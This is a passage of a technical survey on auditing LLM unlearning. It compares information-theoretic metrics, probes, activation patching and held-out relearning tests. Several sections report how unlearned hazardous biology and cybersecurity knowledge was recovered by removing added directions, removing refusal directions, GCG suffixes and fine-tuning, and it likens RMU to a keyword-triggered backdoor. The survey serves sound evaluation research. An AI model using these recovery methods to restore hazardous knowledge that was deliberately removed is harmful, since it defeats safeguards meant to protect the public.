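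The difference-of-entropies method does well here partly because the models it fits suit the artificial data. On real text, it gave 120 bits for pairs of related news articles and 55 bits for English–German translations. For shuffled pairs, which should share no information, it gave −2.4 and −2.6 bits. Mutual information is never negative, so the method can be off by at least that much. Its estimate is not guaranteed to be either an upper or a lower bound, because each log loss may be too high by a different amount. If the model that predicts the text alone is the weaker of the two, the estimate is too large.

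An auditor who controls the data can exceed this limit, because it applies only to methods that must work for every distribution, and a benchmark's designer knows the distribution of the answers. Suppose each invented author had a random 30-digit catalogue number, which has about 100 bits of entropy. If a probe read these numbers perfectly from the activations for 400 authors outside its training set, the auditor could certify about 90 bits with 95% confidence. The margin of error is about 7 bits, after a small adjustment that caps the loss on any one answer.

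### The Information Difference Index

Even a good estimate for one model doesn't show how much knowledge remains after unlearning, because a model that never had the knowledge also scores above zero. *An Information Theoretic Evaluation Metric for Strong Unlearning* (Jeon, Jeung et al., 2024) therefore measures three image classifiers: the original, the unlearned one and one retrained without the forget set. In the main experiments, the forget set consists of whole classes of images, and the label M is 1 for images from a forgotten class and 0 otherwise.

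1. Freeze the model up to layer ℓ. Give the remaining layers new random weights, add a linear layer, and train them as an InfoNCE critic that scores activations against the two values of M.
2. Repeat this for the last few blocks of the network. Earlier blocks give similar values for the original and retrained models.
3. At each layer, subtract the retrained model's value from the unlearned model's, and add up the differences.
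4. Divide by the same sum for the original model.

Writing u, r and o for the unlearned, retrained and original models, the Information Difference Index (IDI) is

IDI = Σ_ℓ [I(Z_ℓᵘ;M) − I(Z_ℓʳ;M)] / Σ_ℓ [I(Z_ℓᵒ;M) − I(Z_ℓʳ;M)]

If the layers' estimates add up to 0.8 bits for the original model, 0.4 for the retrained model and 0.5 for the unlearned one, the index is (0.5 − 0.4)/(0.8 − 0.4) = 0.25. A value of 1 means unlearning has removed nothing from these layers, and 0 means the unlearned model's total matches the retrained model's.

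Jeon and colleagues show the need for such an index with a deliberately superficial method. They freeze all of the original network except its last layer, then train that layer to copy the original's outputs with the forgotten class ruled out, which takes six seconds. Of six methods, this one came closest to the retrained model on a membership inference test, even though it keeps every feature of the forgotten images and its index is exactly 1.

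The table gives results for five models that were made to forget one class of CIFAR-10. All of them scored almost zero on the forgotten class. The membership column gives the percentage of forgotten images that a classifier, using only the model's outputs, labeled as training images.

| Model | Test accuracy | Membership test | IDI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retrained | 95.6% | 10.6% | 0 |
| SALUN | 95.4% | 0.0% | 0.94 |
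| SCRUB | 95.4% | 19.7% | −0.06 |
| EU-10 | 93.6% | 15.2% | −0.35 |
| COLA | 95.4% | 12.6% | 0.01 |

SALUN retrains selected weights with random labels for the forget set. COLA, which Jeon and colleagues propose, first pulls the images of each retained class into a tight cluster, which forces the forgotten images into those clusters. It then fine-tunes the whole network on the retain set.

SALUN and COLA both passed the accuracy tests, but their index values differ sharply. SALUN did not match the retrained model on the membership test, though, so an auditor who required a match there would have caught it without examining the model's internals. CF-5, which fine-tunes only the last five layers, is better evidence for the index. When used to forget five ImageNet classes, it scored zero on them and 10.2% on the membership test, close to the retrained model's 9.4%, but its index was 0.70.

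A simpler experiment supports the ranking. Jeon and colleagues gave each CIFAR-10 model a new, randomly initialized last layer, froze everything else, and trained the new layer on 2% of the data. On test images of the forgotten class, SALUN and two other methods scored over 82%, the retrained model scored at most 41%, and COLA was close to the retrained model. Gao and colleagues' probe reached 77.4% on a retrained CIFAR-10 model, probably because it was trained on many more labeled images. Training the probe on few labels can therefore make differences from a reference model easier to see.

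Although its formula is written in terms of mutual information, the index compares usable information, with V set by the network's own remaining layers. If no two images produce the same activation, true mutual information is at its maximum in all three models, and an index computed from it would be zero divided by zero. The index gives sensible values only because the critics can't extract all the information.

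An untrained network scored −1.28 on CIFAR-10 and −2.96 on CIFAR-100, far below the retrained models, because its features are of little use for recognizing anything. A negative index can therefore be a sign of damage. EU-10, which retrains the last ten layers from scratch, had an index of −0.35 on CIFAR-10 and lost two points of test accuracy. Jeon and colleagues warn against using the index without checking accuracy on the retained classes.

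Language models pose two practical problems. First, Zephyr-7B has 25 more layers after layer 7, so a critic of this design would have to learn over five billion coefficients from a few thousand questions, and an auditor would need a much smaller one. Second, there is usually no retrained model for knowledge from pretraining. Jeon and colleagues suggest using another unlearned model as the reference, which preserves the ranking of the methods but changes their values. With EU-10 as the reference, COLA's index rises from 0.01 to 0.27, and an index of zero means only that a method does as well as EU-10.

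### Splitting the information between two models

Goel and colleagues do without a retrained model in their formula and compare the language model before unlearning with the same model afterwards. Let B be a text's activation before unlearning, A its activation afterwards, and M whether the text belongs to the forget set. Partial information decomposition, a framework for dividing information among several sources, splits what B and A reveal about M into four parts:

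I(M;B) = unique(B) + shared

I(M;A) = unique(A) + shared

I(M;B,A) = unique(B) + unique(A) + shared + synergy

Shared information is available from either activation, unique information from only one, and synergistic information only from both together. For example, if B is a random bit and A equals B only for forget-set texts, neither alone carries information about M, but comparing them reveals it. Goel and colleagues call unique(B) "unlearned knowledge" and the shared part "residual knowledge".

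There are three equations and four unknowns, so one part needs its own definition. Two logistic regression probes on the last hidden layer, one predicting M from B and the other from A, are used to estimate the shared part. Training minimizes the average of their log losses plus a penalty whenever they give different probabilities for the same text. The shared information is H(M) minus the average log loss of the two probes once they agree.

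Requiring the probes to agree limits the estimate to shared information. Suppose half the texts are in the forget set, a probe on B could be right every time, and a probe on A can be right at most 90% of the time. If the probe on B can reproduce the mistakes of the probe on A, both end up with a log loss of 0.47 bits. The shared part is then 0.53 bits, and the other 0.47 count as unlearned. If it can't reproduce them, requiring agreement raises the loss further and the estimate falls. A method could therefore lower its score by changing how the model represents M, without making M any harder to read.

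Goel and colleagues tested five methods on TOFU and MUSE with three model families. These are the TOFU results for the 8-billion-parameter Llama model, in bits, with an added column for the sum.

| Method | Unlearned | Residual | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 0.22 | 0.41 | 0.63 |
| Gradient difference | 0.35 | 0.32 | 0.67 |
| NPO | 0.48 | 0.26 | 0.74 |
| SimNPO | 0.67 | 0.14 | 0.81 |
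| RMU | 0.81 | 0.08 | 0.89 |

A model retrained without the forget set had 0.002 bits of residual knowledge. Of the five methods, RMU left the least residual knowledge in every model family and on both benchmarks.

By the first equation, unlearned and residual knowledge add up to I(M;B), which depends only on the model before unlearning. All five rows start from the same model, so their sums should be equal, but they range from 0.63 to 0.89. On Gemma they range from 0.57 to 0.85. Both spreads are larger than the 0.18-bit gap between NPO and RMU in the residual column. The order of the methods may well be right, since it repeats across models, but the figures are not reliable as amounts of information.

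Goel and colleagues tested whether models with more residual knowledge are more vulnerable to two attacks. One fine-tunes the unlearned model on a few harmless examples, and the other removes a direction in the activations linked to refusal. The coefficients relating residual knowledge to attack success were between 0.60 and 0.71 for fine-tuning and between 0.45 and 0.56 for the other attack. For Min-K%++, a membership test based on the model's outputs, they were lower in every case, between 0.24 and 0.51. The paper calls these figures both correlations and regression coefficients, and the size of a regression coefficient depends on the units. If they are correlations, residual knowledge accounts for between a fifth and half of the variation in attack success. Part of the link could arise because a method that barely changes the model will leave the activations similar and the knowledge easy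 to restore, even if the information about M plays no role in the attack.

### What the membership label does to both metrics

Membership, M, is a reasonable label when a classifier has to forget a class, because the knowledge to be forgotten is the ability to recognize that class. But when a language model has to forget facts, M captures recognition of the subject rather than knowledge of it, so both metrics can fail.

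Because perfect scrambling makes the subject easy to recognize, the IDI of an ideal RMU model could be 1 or above even if no fact remained. Something similar may have happened to Bad-T, which trains an image classifier to copy an incompetent teacher on the forget set. Its IDI was 1.01 on CIFAR-10 and 1.15 on ImageNet, so the forgotten classes were slightly easier to tell apart from the rest after unlearning than before.

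Residual knowledge should react in the same way. If linear probes could separate the two groups of text perfectly in both models, the probes would classify every text the same way in both, and the shared part would be a full bit. Yet RMU has the lowest score. TOFU's invented authors closely resemble one another, so RMU may have scrambled text about the retained authors too, making the two groups harder to separate, though the published scores can't confirm this. The retrained model's 0.002 bits is also surprisingly low, because one might expect a model that has learned only one of the two groups of authors to represent the groups differently.

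RMU's low score also fits poorly with the relearning results on the same benchmark. In Reisizadeh and colleagues' TOFU experiment, a little fine-tuning restored almost all of RMU's lost score on the forget set but much less of NPO's.

Changing the label fixes this. When the forget set is a random selection of images from every class, Jeon and colleagues replace M with the image's correct class and measure the information on forget-set images alone. The equivalent for TOFU is to use the correct answer as the label, test the critic on authors it was not trained on, and subtract the value for a model fine-tuned only on the retained authors.

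Membership remains the right label when the aim is to stop outsiders from detecting which texts a model has seen. *Forgetting-MarI* (Xu, Ni and colleagues, 2025) trains a language model to reduce the mutual information between its next-token predictions and a label for whether they come from retained text alone or from retained and forget-set text together. This limits how well anyone can use a sampled token to tell the two cases apart. If both are equally likely and the information is 0.08 bits, no test can be right more than 66.5% of the time. Facts that also appear in the retained text are meant to survive, so the limit applies to traces of a text rather than knowledge of its subject.

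Goel and colleagues' scores have a practical use of the same kind. They combine the two probes' probabilities, p₁ before unlearning and p₂ after, into a risk score for each question:

½(p₁ + p₂) · (1 − |p₁ − p₂|)

The system declines to answer if the score is above a threshold. For one TOFU question with p₁ = 0.92 and p₂ = 0.85, the score is 0.82 and the threshold is 0.48. On the RMU version of Llama, this filter raised a measure of similarity to the retrained model from 0.72 to 0.83 and lowered general performance from 0.51 to 0.49. The filter recognizes the forget subject, which a membership probe can also do.

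### Measuring scatter without labels

*The Geometry of Ignorance* (Peleg, Alsheich et al., 2026) proposes measures that need neither labels nor a reference model. The paper calls the underlying property activation fragmentation. The measures assume that if a model contains knowledge of a subject, replacing the subject's names with invented ones should change the model's activations in a consistent direction.

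They take a question with its answer, average the activations over all tokens, and do the same for a copy that replaces "Harry Potter" with "Alex Ryden" and "Hogwarts" with "Crystal Academy". Subtracting the second average from the first gives a difference vector, in which the shared grammar and wording should largely cancel. They then divide the questions into ten groups and compute an average direction for each group. Their main score is the mean squared distance between these directions, which is 0 if all ten are identical and close to 2 if they are unrelated.

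A second measure works on the individual difference vectors. With the vectors rescaled to length 1, and with q as the mean squared cosine between pairs of them, it equals

S₂ = −log₂[(1 + (n − 1)q)/n]

for n vectors. It is 0 if they all lie along one line and log₂ n if they are all perpendicular. For 100 vectors with q = 0.1, S₂ is 3.2 bits, as if the vectors were spread evenly over about nine directions.

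Peleg and colleagues compared 96 questions about Harry Potter with 100 TOFU questions on ten models that had never seen TOFU. All nine of their measures separated the known subject from the unknown one on average, but the gap varied widely between models. At layer 18 of Gemma-2B, the main score was 0.22 for Harry Potter and 1.32 for TOFU, while for Qwen2.5-14B the scores were 1.12 and 1.15, respectively. The paper's headline result is an effect size of 21.5 for a variant that uses squared cosines, at whichever layer separated the subjects best. An effect size is the gap between the averages divided by the typical spread within each group. When the researchers extracted the activations again for nine models, the effect size for the same variant and subjects was 0.92.

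Repeated names also confound the comparison. Most of the Harry Potter questions contain the same few names, which always get the same replacements. The TOFU questions come from a collection about 200 authors, each with a different name and replacement. Swapping the same names repeatedly will produce similar difference vectors even in a model that knows nothing about the books. Comparisons with Star Wars and other Harry Potter questions have the same weakness. Running the measures on an untrained network, or on a set of questions about one invented author, would show how much of the gap comes from the repeated names.

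Scrambling can also lower the scatter. If an RMU model moves the representations of text about Harry Potter to the fixed target but leaves those of the renamed copy alone, every difference vector will contain the same large component pointing toward the target. The vectors will then agree closely, as they would for a well-known subject. An auditor should check where the representations of the renamed text end up before interpreting low scatter as knowledge.

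To test whether scatter predicts recovery, Peleg and colleagues applied five unlearning methods, including RMU, to three models and three subjects. They then ran four attacks on 44 or 45 of the resulting models.

| Attack | Strongest rank correlation with recovery | Measure |
|---|---|---|
| Five solved examples in the prompt | −0.51 | scatter of group directions |
| GCG suffix search | −0.51 | similarity of the unsubtracted activations |
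| Steering the activations | +0.48 | S₂ of the difference vectors |
| Membership inference | none significant | |

A correlation of 0.5 accounts for about a quarter of the variation in rank. Only the result for examples in the prompt was both statistically significant and stable when the researchers left out one model at a time. In that setting, the attack recovered almost nothing from any model, so the score predicts small differences. Searching each layer separately gave correlations as strong as −0.89, but the search used only 15 models and involved many comparisons. Peleg and colleagues present it as exploratory.

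The direction of the relationship also depends on the attack. More scatter was associated with less recovery through examples in the prompt, but more recovery through GCG and steering. Peleg and colleagues suggest that examples work by restoring one coherent direction, while GCG and steering work better when there are many directions to use, but they haven't tested this explanation. They recommend the measures for screening because they require little computation, with only two passes through the model per question. Because the same score can mean lower risk from one attack and higher risk from another, a model that passes the screen still needs to be tested with the attacks themselves.

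## Testing whether the scrambling can be undone inside the model

An auditor can also test for hidden knowledge by reversing what unlearning did to the activations. If scrambling only hides the knowledge, removing what it added should restore the correct answers without further training. If the model still answers incorrectly, either the knowledge is gone or the auditor removed the wrong thing.

This test doesn't need a trained probe. The model's own later layers process the corrected activations, and they can't learn the answers from the audit because they aren't trained during it. The correction must not contain the answers either. Removing the same direction for every question meets this condition, because one fixed vector can't store the answers to a thousand different questions. By the data processing inequality, the removal can't add information about the answer to the activations,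 so any improvement in the model's answers must come from information already in the activations or the later layers.

### One added direction

Arditi and Chughtai (2024) ran this test on the RMU version of Zephyr-7B in a project of a few days. They gave the original and the unlearned model the same prompts and compared the last token's activations. The two models diverged sharply at the layer where RMU sets its target, and there the unlearned model's activations also became much longer. Most of the change lay along one direction for biology and another for cybersecurity, which Arditi and Chughtai estimated from the average difference between the models. If û is such a direction, scaled to length 1, removing it from an activation h gives

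h′ = h − (h·û)û

and leaves everything perpendicular to û as it was.

Removing the two directions made the model write coherent text again instead of gibberish, and brought its activations closer to the original model's. It also recovered about 71% of the lost WMDP score in biology and 45% in cybersecurity. Based on the accuracies Li and colleagues reported, a 71% recovery would raise biology accuracy from 31.2% to about 54%.

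A fixed vector can do this much damage because Zephyr-7B rescales each activation to a standard length before a layer processes it. Suppose an activation of length 1 gains a perpendicular vector of length 10. The total length is √101, or about 10, so rescaling shrinks the original content to about a tenth of its usual size. As in the example of the shrunken signal, the content is still there, but the later layers were trained on it at full size.

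RMU's loss is lowest when the activations equal the target c·u, with none of the old content left. The recovery shows that training stopped well short of this, probably because each layer adds its output to the activation it receives. Adding the same long vector brings the activations for every forget-set text close to the target, but canceling the old content would take a different correction for each text.

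The direction also has to stay the same throughout training. When Dang and colleagues redrew the random vector at every step of their RAd method, the model failed to unlearn. But a fixed direction makes the effect of the training easier to remove.

### The part that did not return

More than a quarter of the lost biology score and more than half of the lost cybersecurity score stayed lost. Arditi and Chughtai suggested that this was because RMU had repurposed some neurons. The training code changes what the neurons in the edited MLPs write but not what makes them fire. A neuron that used to contribute something useful on hazardous text would still fire there but would now write part of the scrambling vector, so removing the vector would not restore the old contribution. Their preliminary experiments testing this explanation were inconclusive.

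The test itself could also cause some of the shortfall. The estimated direction is an average, so it misses whatever varies from prompt to prompt. The projection also removes any original content that lies along that direction.

Sharma and Trivedi (2026), in *Representational Inertia*, reported results that count against a simple version of the repurposing explanation. On 1,273 biology questions, the original Zephyr-7B scored 65.0% and the RMU version 30.3%. Restoring the original weights of one edited layer raised the RMU score to 63% for the first layer, 62% for the second and 47% for the third. With only the first layer restored, any repurposed neurons in the other two remained, yet accuracy was only about two points below the original's. Lost contributions in those two layers therefore can't explain much of the shortfall unless the first layer is damaged too.

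### RMU as a learned trigger

In Arditi and Chughtai's account, as summarized in *Applying sparse autoencoders to unlearn knowledge in language models* (2024), the edited layers detect a hazardous prompt, then add a large vector that overwrites the existing activations. *An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety* (2024) likewise describes RMU as a switch that is highly sensitive to keywords and, once on, distorts the activations of every later token in the prompt.

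The backdoor comparison by Dang and colleagues uses the same idea. To measure how easily the trigger fires by accident, they replaced one wrong option in general-knowledge questions from MMLU with a virus name common in the forget set. The right answer stayed the same, but accuracy was 19.0% below the original model's for RMU, 30.2% for Adaptive RMU and 20.8% for RSV. Accuracy tended to fall further as they made the target vector longer.

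These drops are weak evidence about scrambling specifically, because six methods without a random target, based on NPO and similar training, lost 43.3% on average. *LLM Unlearning Reveals a Stronger-Than-Expected Coreset Effect in Current Benchmarks* (2025) provides more specific evidence. It trained RMU on only the keywords from the biology forget set, and this produced most of the usual drop in WMDP accuracy. Keywords alone don't state the facts that the model is supposed to lose, so the training probably taught it to recognize the subject.

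If this reading is right, a low score on a forget-set question mainly shows that the edited layers detected the subject. It doesn't show whether the model would answer correctly if the trigger had not fired.

### Replications on newer models

A 2026 replication applied the same kind of test to six unlearned versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which scored 73.2% on WMDP biology before unlearning. The table lists the four versions for which removing a direction raised the score. ILU-RMU is a variant of RMU designed to withstand later fine-tuning, and IDK-AP trains the model to answer that it doesn't know.

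| Method | Share of the lost accuracy regained | Accuracy with the direction removed | Accuracy before removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| NPO | 64% | 56.4% | 26.6% |
| ILU-RMU | 61% | 57.9% | 34.3% |
| RMU | 57% | 53.9% | 28.0% |
| IDK-AP | 19% | 42.1% | 34.9% |

MMLU accuracy stayed flat, and removing random directions had no significant effect, so the recovery doesn't come from just any disturbance to the model. Removing ILU-RMU's refusal direction cut its refusal rate from 98% to 0% but did not recover any of its biology score, so the model was not simply declining to answer.

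The multiple-choice scores probably overstate how much knowledge came back, because the benchmark records only which option the model assigns the highest probability. When the RMU model also had to explain its newly correct answers, its reasoning supported the answer in 40% of cases. The rate was only 63% for questions it had answered correctly both before and after the removal, so some of the unsupported reasoning reflects a general weakness of the unlearned model. The NPO model wrote incoherent text whatever the question, which makes its 64% score hard to interpret as recovered knowledge.

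Other unlearning methods can also leave a reversible shift. In *Multilingual Unlearning in LLMs*, Xiang, Ohrimenko and colleagues (2026) taught models TOFU's invented facts in five languages, then trained them to prefer "I don't know" answers on the forget set. Steering the activations along a single direction recovered about 50% of the unlearned knowledge in Qwen2.5-7B and 90% in Gemma2-9B. Adversarial research, including *An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety*, has repeatedly found that supposedly unlearned knowledge can resurface.

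### Replacing activations with the original model's

A more drastic correction replaces the unlearned model's activations at some layer with the original model's activations for the same question. The unlearned model's remaining layers then compute the answer. The model that supplies the activations is called the donor, and the model that completes the computation is called the receiver.

In *Dissecting Fine-Tuning Unlearning in Large Language Models*, Hong, Zou and colleagues (2024) used an early version of this test on two methods that don't scramble representations. They treated each MLP as a memory, with vectors that hold knowledge and coefficients that determine how strongly each vector contributes to the output. Their recovery score is 1 when the restored model's logits match the original's and 0 when they are no closer than before. Restoring the vectors scored below 0.001. Restoring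 the coefficients in the last two or three layers scored at least 0.8, and restoring both coefficients and attention outputs scored above 0.9. They concluded that unlearning had changed how the models retrieve knowledge but left the stored knowledge in place.

Sharma and Trivedi applied the replacement test to RMU. Inserting the original Zephyr-7B's activations after the first of the three edited layers raised accuracy on the biology questions from 30.6% to 63.2%, even though the other two edited layers still ran. Inserting them after the second edited layer raised it to 65.8%, about the same as the original model. ELM and SimNPO also recovered nearly all their lost accuracy, though ELM needed more of its edited layers replaced.

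The donor can answer the questions itself, so the correct answers may have come from its activations. Sharma and Trivedi checked this by giving the donor the same questions with the options in a different order, so that the right answer had a different letter. With the donor's activations inserted after the first edited layer, the RMU model chose the letter that was right for the donor's version 60.6% of the time and the letter that was right for its own version 12.6% of the time. The second figure is close to the 13.1% expected if the remaining 39.4% had been spread evenly over the other three letters. The RMU model was therefore answering the donor's version of the question rather than its own.

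Shuffling the options shows where the answer's letter came from, but not which model supplied the fact. The donor's activations might already have contained the answer, or they might have contained only a readable copy of the question, which the receiver's later layers then answered using information stored in their own weights. The shuffled test would give the same result in both cases.

Kim, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *TULIP*, show that the receiver need not have been trained on the facts. They used a version of Llama-3.1-8B that had not been trained on the TOFU forget set. Without intervention, it predicted 61% of the answers' tokens correctly, since many are ordinary words that are easy to guess. When they replaced a single activation, at the position where the next token is predicted, with one from a model trained on the facts, accuracy rose to 100%. The layer at which this replacement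 produced the correct token varied widely from token to token.

Recovery after replacement therefore shows only that the later layers can still use the original model's activations. The same problem appears in *Suppression or Deletion* (Jang, Lee and colleagues, 2026), which tested image classifiers. Jang and colleagues restored the features that the original model used to recognize birds, amplifying the correction tenfold. In a model retrained without the bird class, accuracy on birds rose from 0% to between 96% and 100%, depending on the layer. They attribute this to features left over from pretraining, but the amplified features could also have supplied the class information. Only EU-K, which resets some of the network's layers, stayed at 0% at every layer, possibly only because the reset layers could not use the old features.

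As with probes, the best control would be to repeat the test on a reference model, inserting the same activations at the same layer. This is possible for TOFU but not for WMDP.

### Recovery without a donor

Sharma and Trivedi also tried a correction that uses nothing from the original model. From the RMU model's own activations, they removed a direction that separates hazardous biology questions from general ones. Biology accuracy on 891 held-out questions rose from 31.0% to 48.9%, which closed about half of the gap to the original model, and MMLU accuracy did not fall. Using a random vector of the same length instead left biology accuracy at 31.2%. Cybersecurity accuracy rose only from 31.3% to 33.2%, which fits Arditi and Chughtai's finding that each subject has its own direction.

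This result is the strongest evidence here that the RMU model retains some of the knowledge, because no donor can have supplied it. It doesn't show how much the model retains, because clearing the scrambling also restores the model's ability to process the question, and that can be enough to eliminate implausible options without the hazardous knowledge. Without a reference model, we can't tell how much of the 18-point gain comes from eliminating options this way.

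Probes on the same RMU model gave similar results. A linear probe for the letter of the right answer reached 33%, against 67% on the original model. A probe that scored each option separately reached 48%, against 63%. If the answers are equally common, Fano's inequality implies at least 0.02 bits of information about the answer from the 33% score and at least 0.18 bits from the 48% score. The near-chance results that Li and colleagues reported for linear probes may therefore be partly due to training the probes to predict the letter.

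### Reversing donor and receiver

Lee, Kim and Jo (2026), in *Measuring the Depth of LLM Unlearning via Activation Patching*, make the unlearned model the donor and the original model the receiver. This tests the activations of the model under audit, but the original model's later layers know the facts and might fill in whatever is missing. A reference model corrects for that. Lee and colleagues first insert the activations of a model retrained without the forget set and measure how far the log-probability of the right answer falls. They then do the same with the unlearned model's activations. The score for a layer is

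erasure = (fall with the unlearned model) / (fall with the retrained model)

limited to the range from 0 to 1. In one of their examples, the falls at one layer were 0.30 and 1.30, which gives 0.23, so most of the knowledge was still available there. The overall score is an average that gives more weight to layers where the retrained model causes a larger fall.

Lee and colleagues checked the score on 1-billion-parameter Llama models trained without 10%, 50% and 100% of TOFU's forget set, and got 0.15, 0.50 and 1.00 respectively. A threshold of 0.77 best separated models that had seen the forget set from those that hadn't. The RMU model they selected scored 0.67, which groups it with the models that still have the knowledge. NPO, at 0.62, and SimNPO, at 0.74, also fell below the threshold.

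This score can exaggerate how much information scrambling erases. If an unlearned activation is the old one plus a long fixed vector, inserting it disrupts the original model too. The log-probability may then fall even further than it does with the retrained model's activations, in which case the score is capped at 1. An auditor can reduce this error by subtracting the average shift in activations between the original and unlearned models before inserting them.

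## Relearning tests on held-out facts

Probes and activation patches measure what a model computes for a particular prompt, so they can miss a fact that is stored in the weights but that the prompt no longer retrieves. Suppose layer 20 stores the year an organization was founded, and adds it to the activations only when earlier layers pass on a readable question. If scrambling at layer 7 makes the question unreadable, layer 20 adds nothing, and an ordinary probe can't detect the year at any layer. Fine-tuning that makes the question readable again would cause layer 20 to add the year again, even if the training text never mentioned it.

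The simplest relearning test fine-tunes the unlearned model on the forget set and counts the steps until its accuracy returns. The result is ambiguous because the training text contains the answers, so a model that had never known the facts would also learn them. Deeb and Roger point out that there is no reliable baseline for how many steps such a model should need. Some unlearning methods also make fine-tuning slower without removing anything, so the count can be high even when the model still holds the facts.

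### Training on some facts and testing on others

Deeb and Roger avoid this ambiguity by testing only facts that the retraining leaves out.

1. Choose facts that the model knows and that nobody could realistically guess from one another or from the rest of the training data.
2. Unlearn all of them.
3. Split them at random into a training part, T, and a test part, V.
4. Retrain the unlearned model on T.
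5. Measure its accuracy on V.

Unlearning treats the retraining facts (T) and the held-out facts (V) alike, so if it only hid them, retraining that recovers T should often recover V too. Because T contains no information about V, retraining on T can't teach the model the answers about V.

Deeb and Roger built four datasets of multiple-choice questions.

| Dataset | Facts to forget | Source of the model's knowledge | Retain set |
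|---|---|---|---|
| Years | Major 20th-century events and their dates | Pretraining | Educational web text |
| MMLU | Exam questions from five broad categories | Pretraining | Five other categories |
| WMDP-Deduped | Questions on biology and cybersecurity | Pretraining | Educational web text |
| Random Birthdays | Random names with random birth years | Fine-tuning | Some MMLU categories |

The original WMDP was unsuitable because many of its questions overlap. For example, two questions are about what "grunts" are in Covenant, a hacking tool, and differ only slightly in wording. Deeb and Roger removed questions that test a skill, along with any pair that a text-similarity model rated as close. This left 785 of the 3,260 biology and cybersecurity questions. In each dataset they used five groups of 157 questions, with four groups (628 questions) as T and the fifth as V. For MMLU, each group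 was a whole category, so the training and test questions came from different fields.

Deeb and Roger tested three unlearning methods, mainly on Llama 3 8B. Gradient difference trains the model to do worse on the forget set and better on the retain set. RMU scrambles the activations. The third method trains the model on sentences that state each wrong option as fact. All three methods used plain sentences that GPT-4o wrote from the questions, while the retraining and testing used the multiple-choice format. Deeb and Roger adjusted the strength of each method so that accuracy on retained knowledge fell by no more than 5% of its original value.

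Their main measure is the recovery rate:

recovery rate = (accuracy on V of the unlearned model after retraining) / (accuracy on V of the original model after the same retraining)

The original model gets the same retraining on T because this retraining can raise any model's score, for instance by teaching the model how to answer such questions.

### Facts from pretraining and facts from fine-tuning

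For facts learned in pretraining, the recovery rate was at least 88% for all three methods. Stronger unlearning did little to prevent recovery. On the Years dataset, Deeb and Roger increased the strength of RMU until accuracy on retained knowledge had dropped to 25%, the level of guessing on four-way questions, and retraining still recovered most of the unlearned dates. Retraining also recovered most of the lost accuracy in the RMU version of Zephyr-7B that Li and colleagues had released.

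The recovery rate does not subtract lucky guesses, so 88% slightly overstates how much knowledge returned. If the original model scores 65% after retraining and the unlearned model scores 57.2%, the recovery rate is 88%. A model that only guesses would score 25%, which gives a rate of 38%. Subtracting those 25 points from both scores leaves the unlearned model with 32.2 of 40 points, or about 80%.

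The correction matters more for the invented birthdays. RMU again had a high recovery rate, but gradient difference and training on wrong answers had rates below 35%. When Deeb and Roger retrained a model that had never seen any of the birthdays, it reached at most 31.2% on V. If the original model scored close to 100%, as a model that had memorized the birthdays should, we would expect a recovery rate of about 31% from a model with no knowledge left. The two methods with low rates may therefore have removed most of what fine-tuning had added.

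Deeb and Roger suspect that fine-tuning makes shallow changes that are easy to reverse. They have only one dataset of this kind, but the result is a reason for caution with TOFU, where the model also learns about invented authors through fine-tuning. A method that passes on TOFU may still fail on knowledge from pretraining, which includes the hazardous knowledge that RMU targets.

### What can spoil the test

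The test fails if T helps a model guess V. *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive* (Feng, Xu et al., 2025) found this problem in a multiple-choice version of TOFU. The researchers fine-tuned Phi-1.5, which came out before TOFU existed, on 100, 200 or 500 of its 2,000 questions. Accuracy on the other questions rose significantly, although the model could not have known anything about TOFU's fictional authors beforehand. There are ten questions per author, so if the researchers drew the 500 at random, they trained on at least one question about roughly 94% of the authors. The wrong options may also have been easy to recognize.

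As a control, an auditor can give the same retraining to a model that never learned the facts and subtract its score from the unlearned model's. Deeb and Roger retrained such a model on the birthdays, but reported its score separately instead of subtracting it. For facts from pretraining, there is usually no such model. An auditor could instead write questions in the same style about discoveries made after the model's training data ended, and check whether retraining on some of them improves the model's score on the rest.

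Small flaws in the data can also change the result in hard-to-predict ways. In an early version of the birthday dataset, a few names appeared more than once with different birth years, and retraining recovered the facts after every unlearning method. After Deeb and Roger replaced the duplicates, retraining no longer recovered most of the facts after gradient difference or training on wrong answers. They don't explain why, and because the duplicates' birth years differed, learning one would not have revealed the other.

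Retraining can also restore skills other than the forgotten knowledge. Ataee and Triantafillou (2026), in *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE*, classify unlearning as "globally destructive" when it affects general text roughly as much as text on the targeted subject. A badly damaged model may be unable to follow a multiple-choice question on any subject. If retraining repairs this, the model may score above 25% just by eliminating implausible options. The same can happen when an auditor removes the scrambling. The auditor should therefore measure general accuracy before and after retraining. The 5% limit on lost accuracy reduces the problem because it excludes models with that much damage. Dividing by the retrained original's score corrects for practice with the question format, but not for repaired damage, because the original never had that damage.

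A weak training setup causes the opposite error, in which the test misses knowledge that remains. Deeb and Roger tried six learning rates and measured accuracy after each of six passes through T. They also compared loss functions, and recovery was best when the model trained on the whole question and the answer's letter and text. Feng and colleagues found that relearning tended to need fewer examples when its text matched the format of the unlearning text. An auditor who tries only one format could easily underestimate what remains.

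Choosing the best of many settings inflates the score, just as choosing the best layer does for a probe. If a model only guessed, and the 36 combinations of learning rate and number of passes gave independent scores on 314 test questions (two runs of 157), its best score would average about 30%. The never-taught model's 31.2% may therefore reflect little more than guessing and this selection. Choosing the setting or layer on a separate validation set avoids the bias.

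One can check whether the setup is strong enough by trying it on a model known to contain hidden facts. Deeb and Roger built such a model by training only the first half of its layers on random birthdays until it was 98% accurate. They then trained only the second half to unlearn some of the birthdays, using others as the retain set. The first half had not changed, so the facts were still there. After unlearning, accuracy was 35% on the unlearned birthdays and 82% on the retained ones. Retraining raised accuracy on the unlearned birthdays to 83%.

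Methods that slow fine-tuning need to be tested with a wider range of training settings. RepNoise, for example, adds noise to a model's representations of harmful text to make the model harder to retrain. Deeb and Roger tested a model supplied by RepNoise's developers, trying many learning rates and training lengths. At the best settings, it did as well on V as the original model did after fine-tuning.

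### Why high and low scores are not equally informative

If the controls are sound, a high score on V shows that the model retained the knowledge. The retraining data doesn't contain the answers, and a model without that knowledge does poorly after the same training, so the extra correct answers must come from information already in the weights.

A low score has at least two explanations. The facts may be gone, or training on T may not have undone whatever hides V. Deeb and Roger give the example of a method that hides each fact in a different part of the network, so that exposing one fact would not expose the others.

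Qian, Suriyakumar and colleagues (2025), in *Layered Unlearning for Adversarial Relearning*, divide the forget set into groups A, B and C and unlearn them in stages. They first unlearn A while training the model to keep B and C, then unlearn A and B while keeping C, and finally unlearn all three. The first stage has to hide A in a way that leaves B and C accessible, so retraining on B or C later may leave A hidden.

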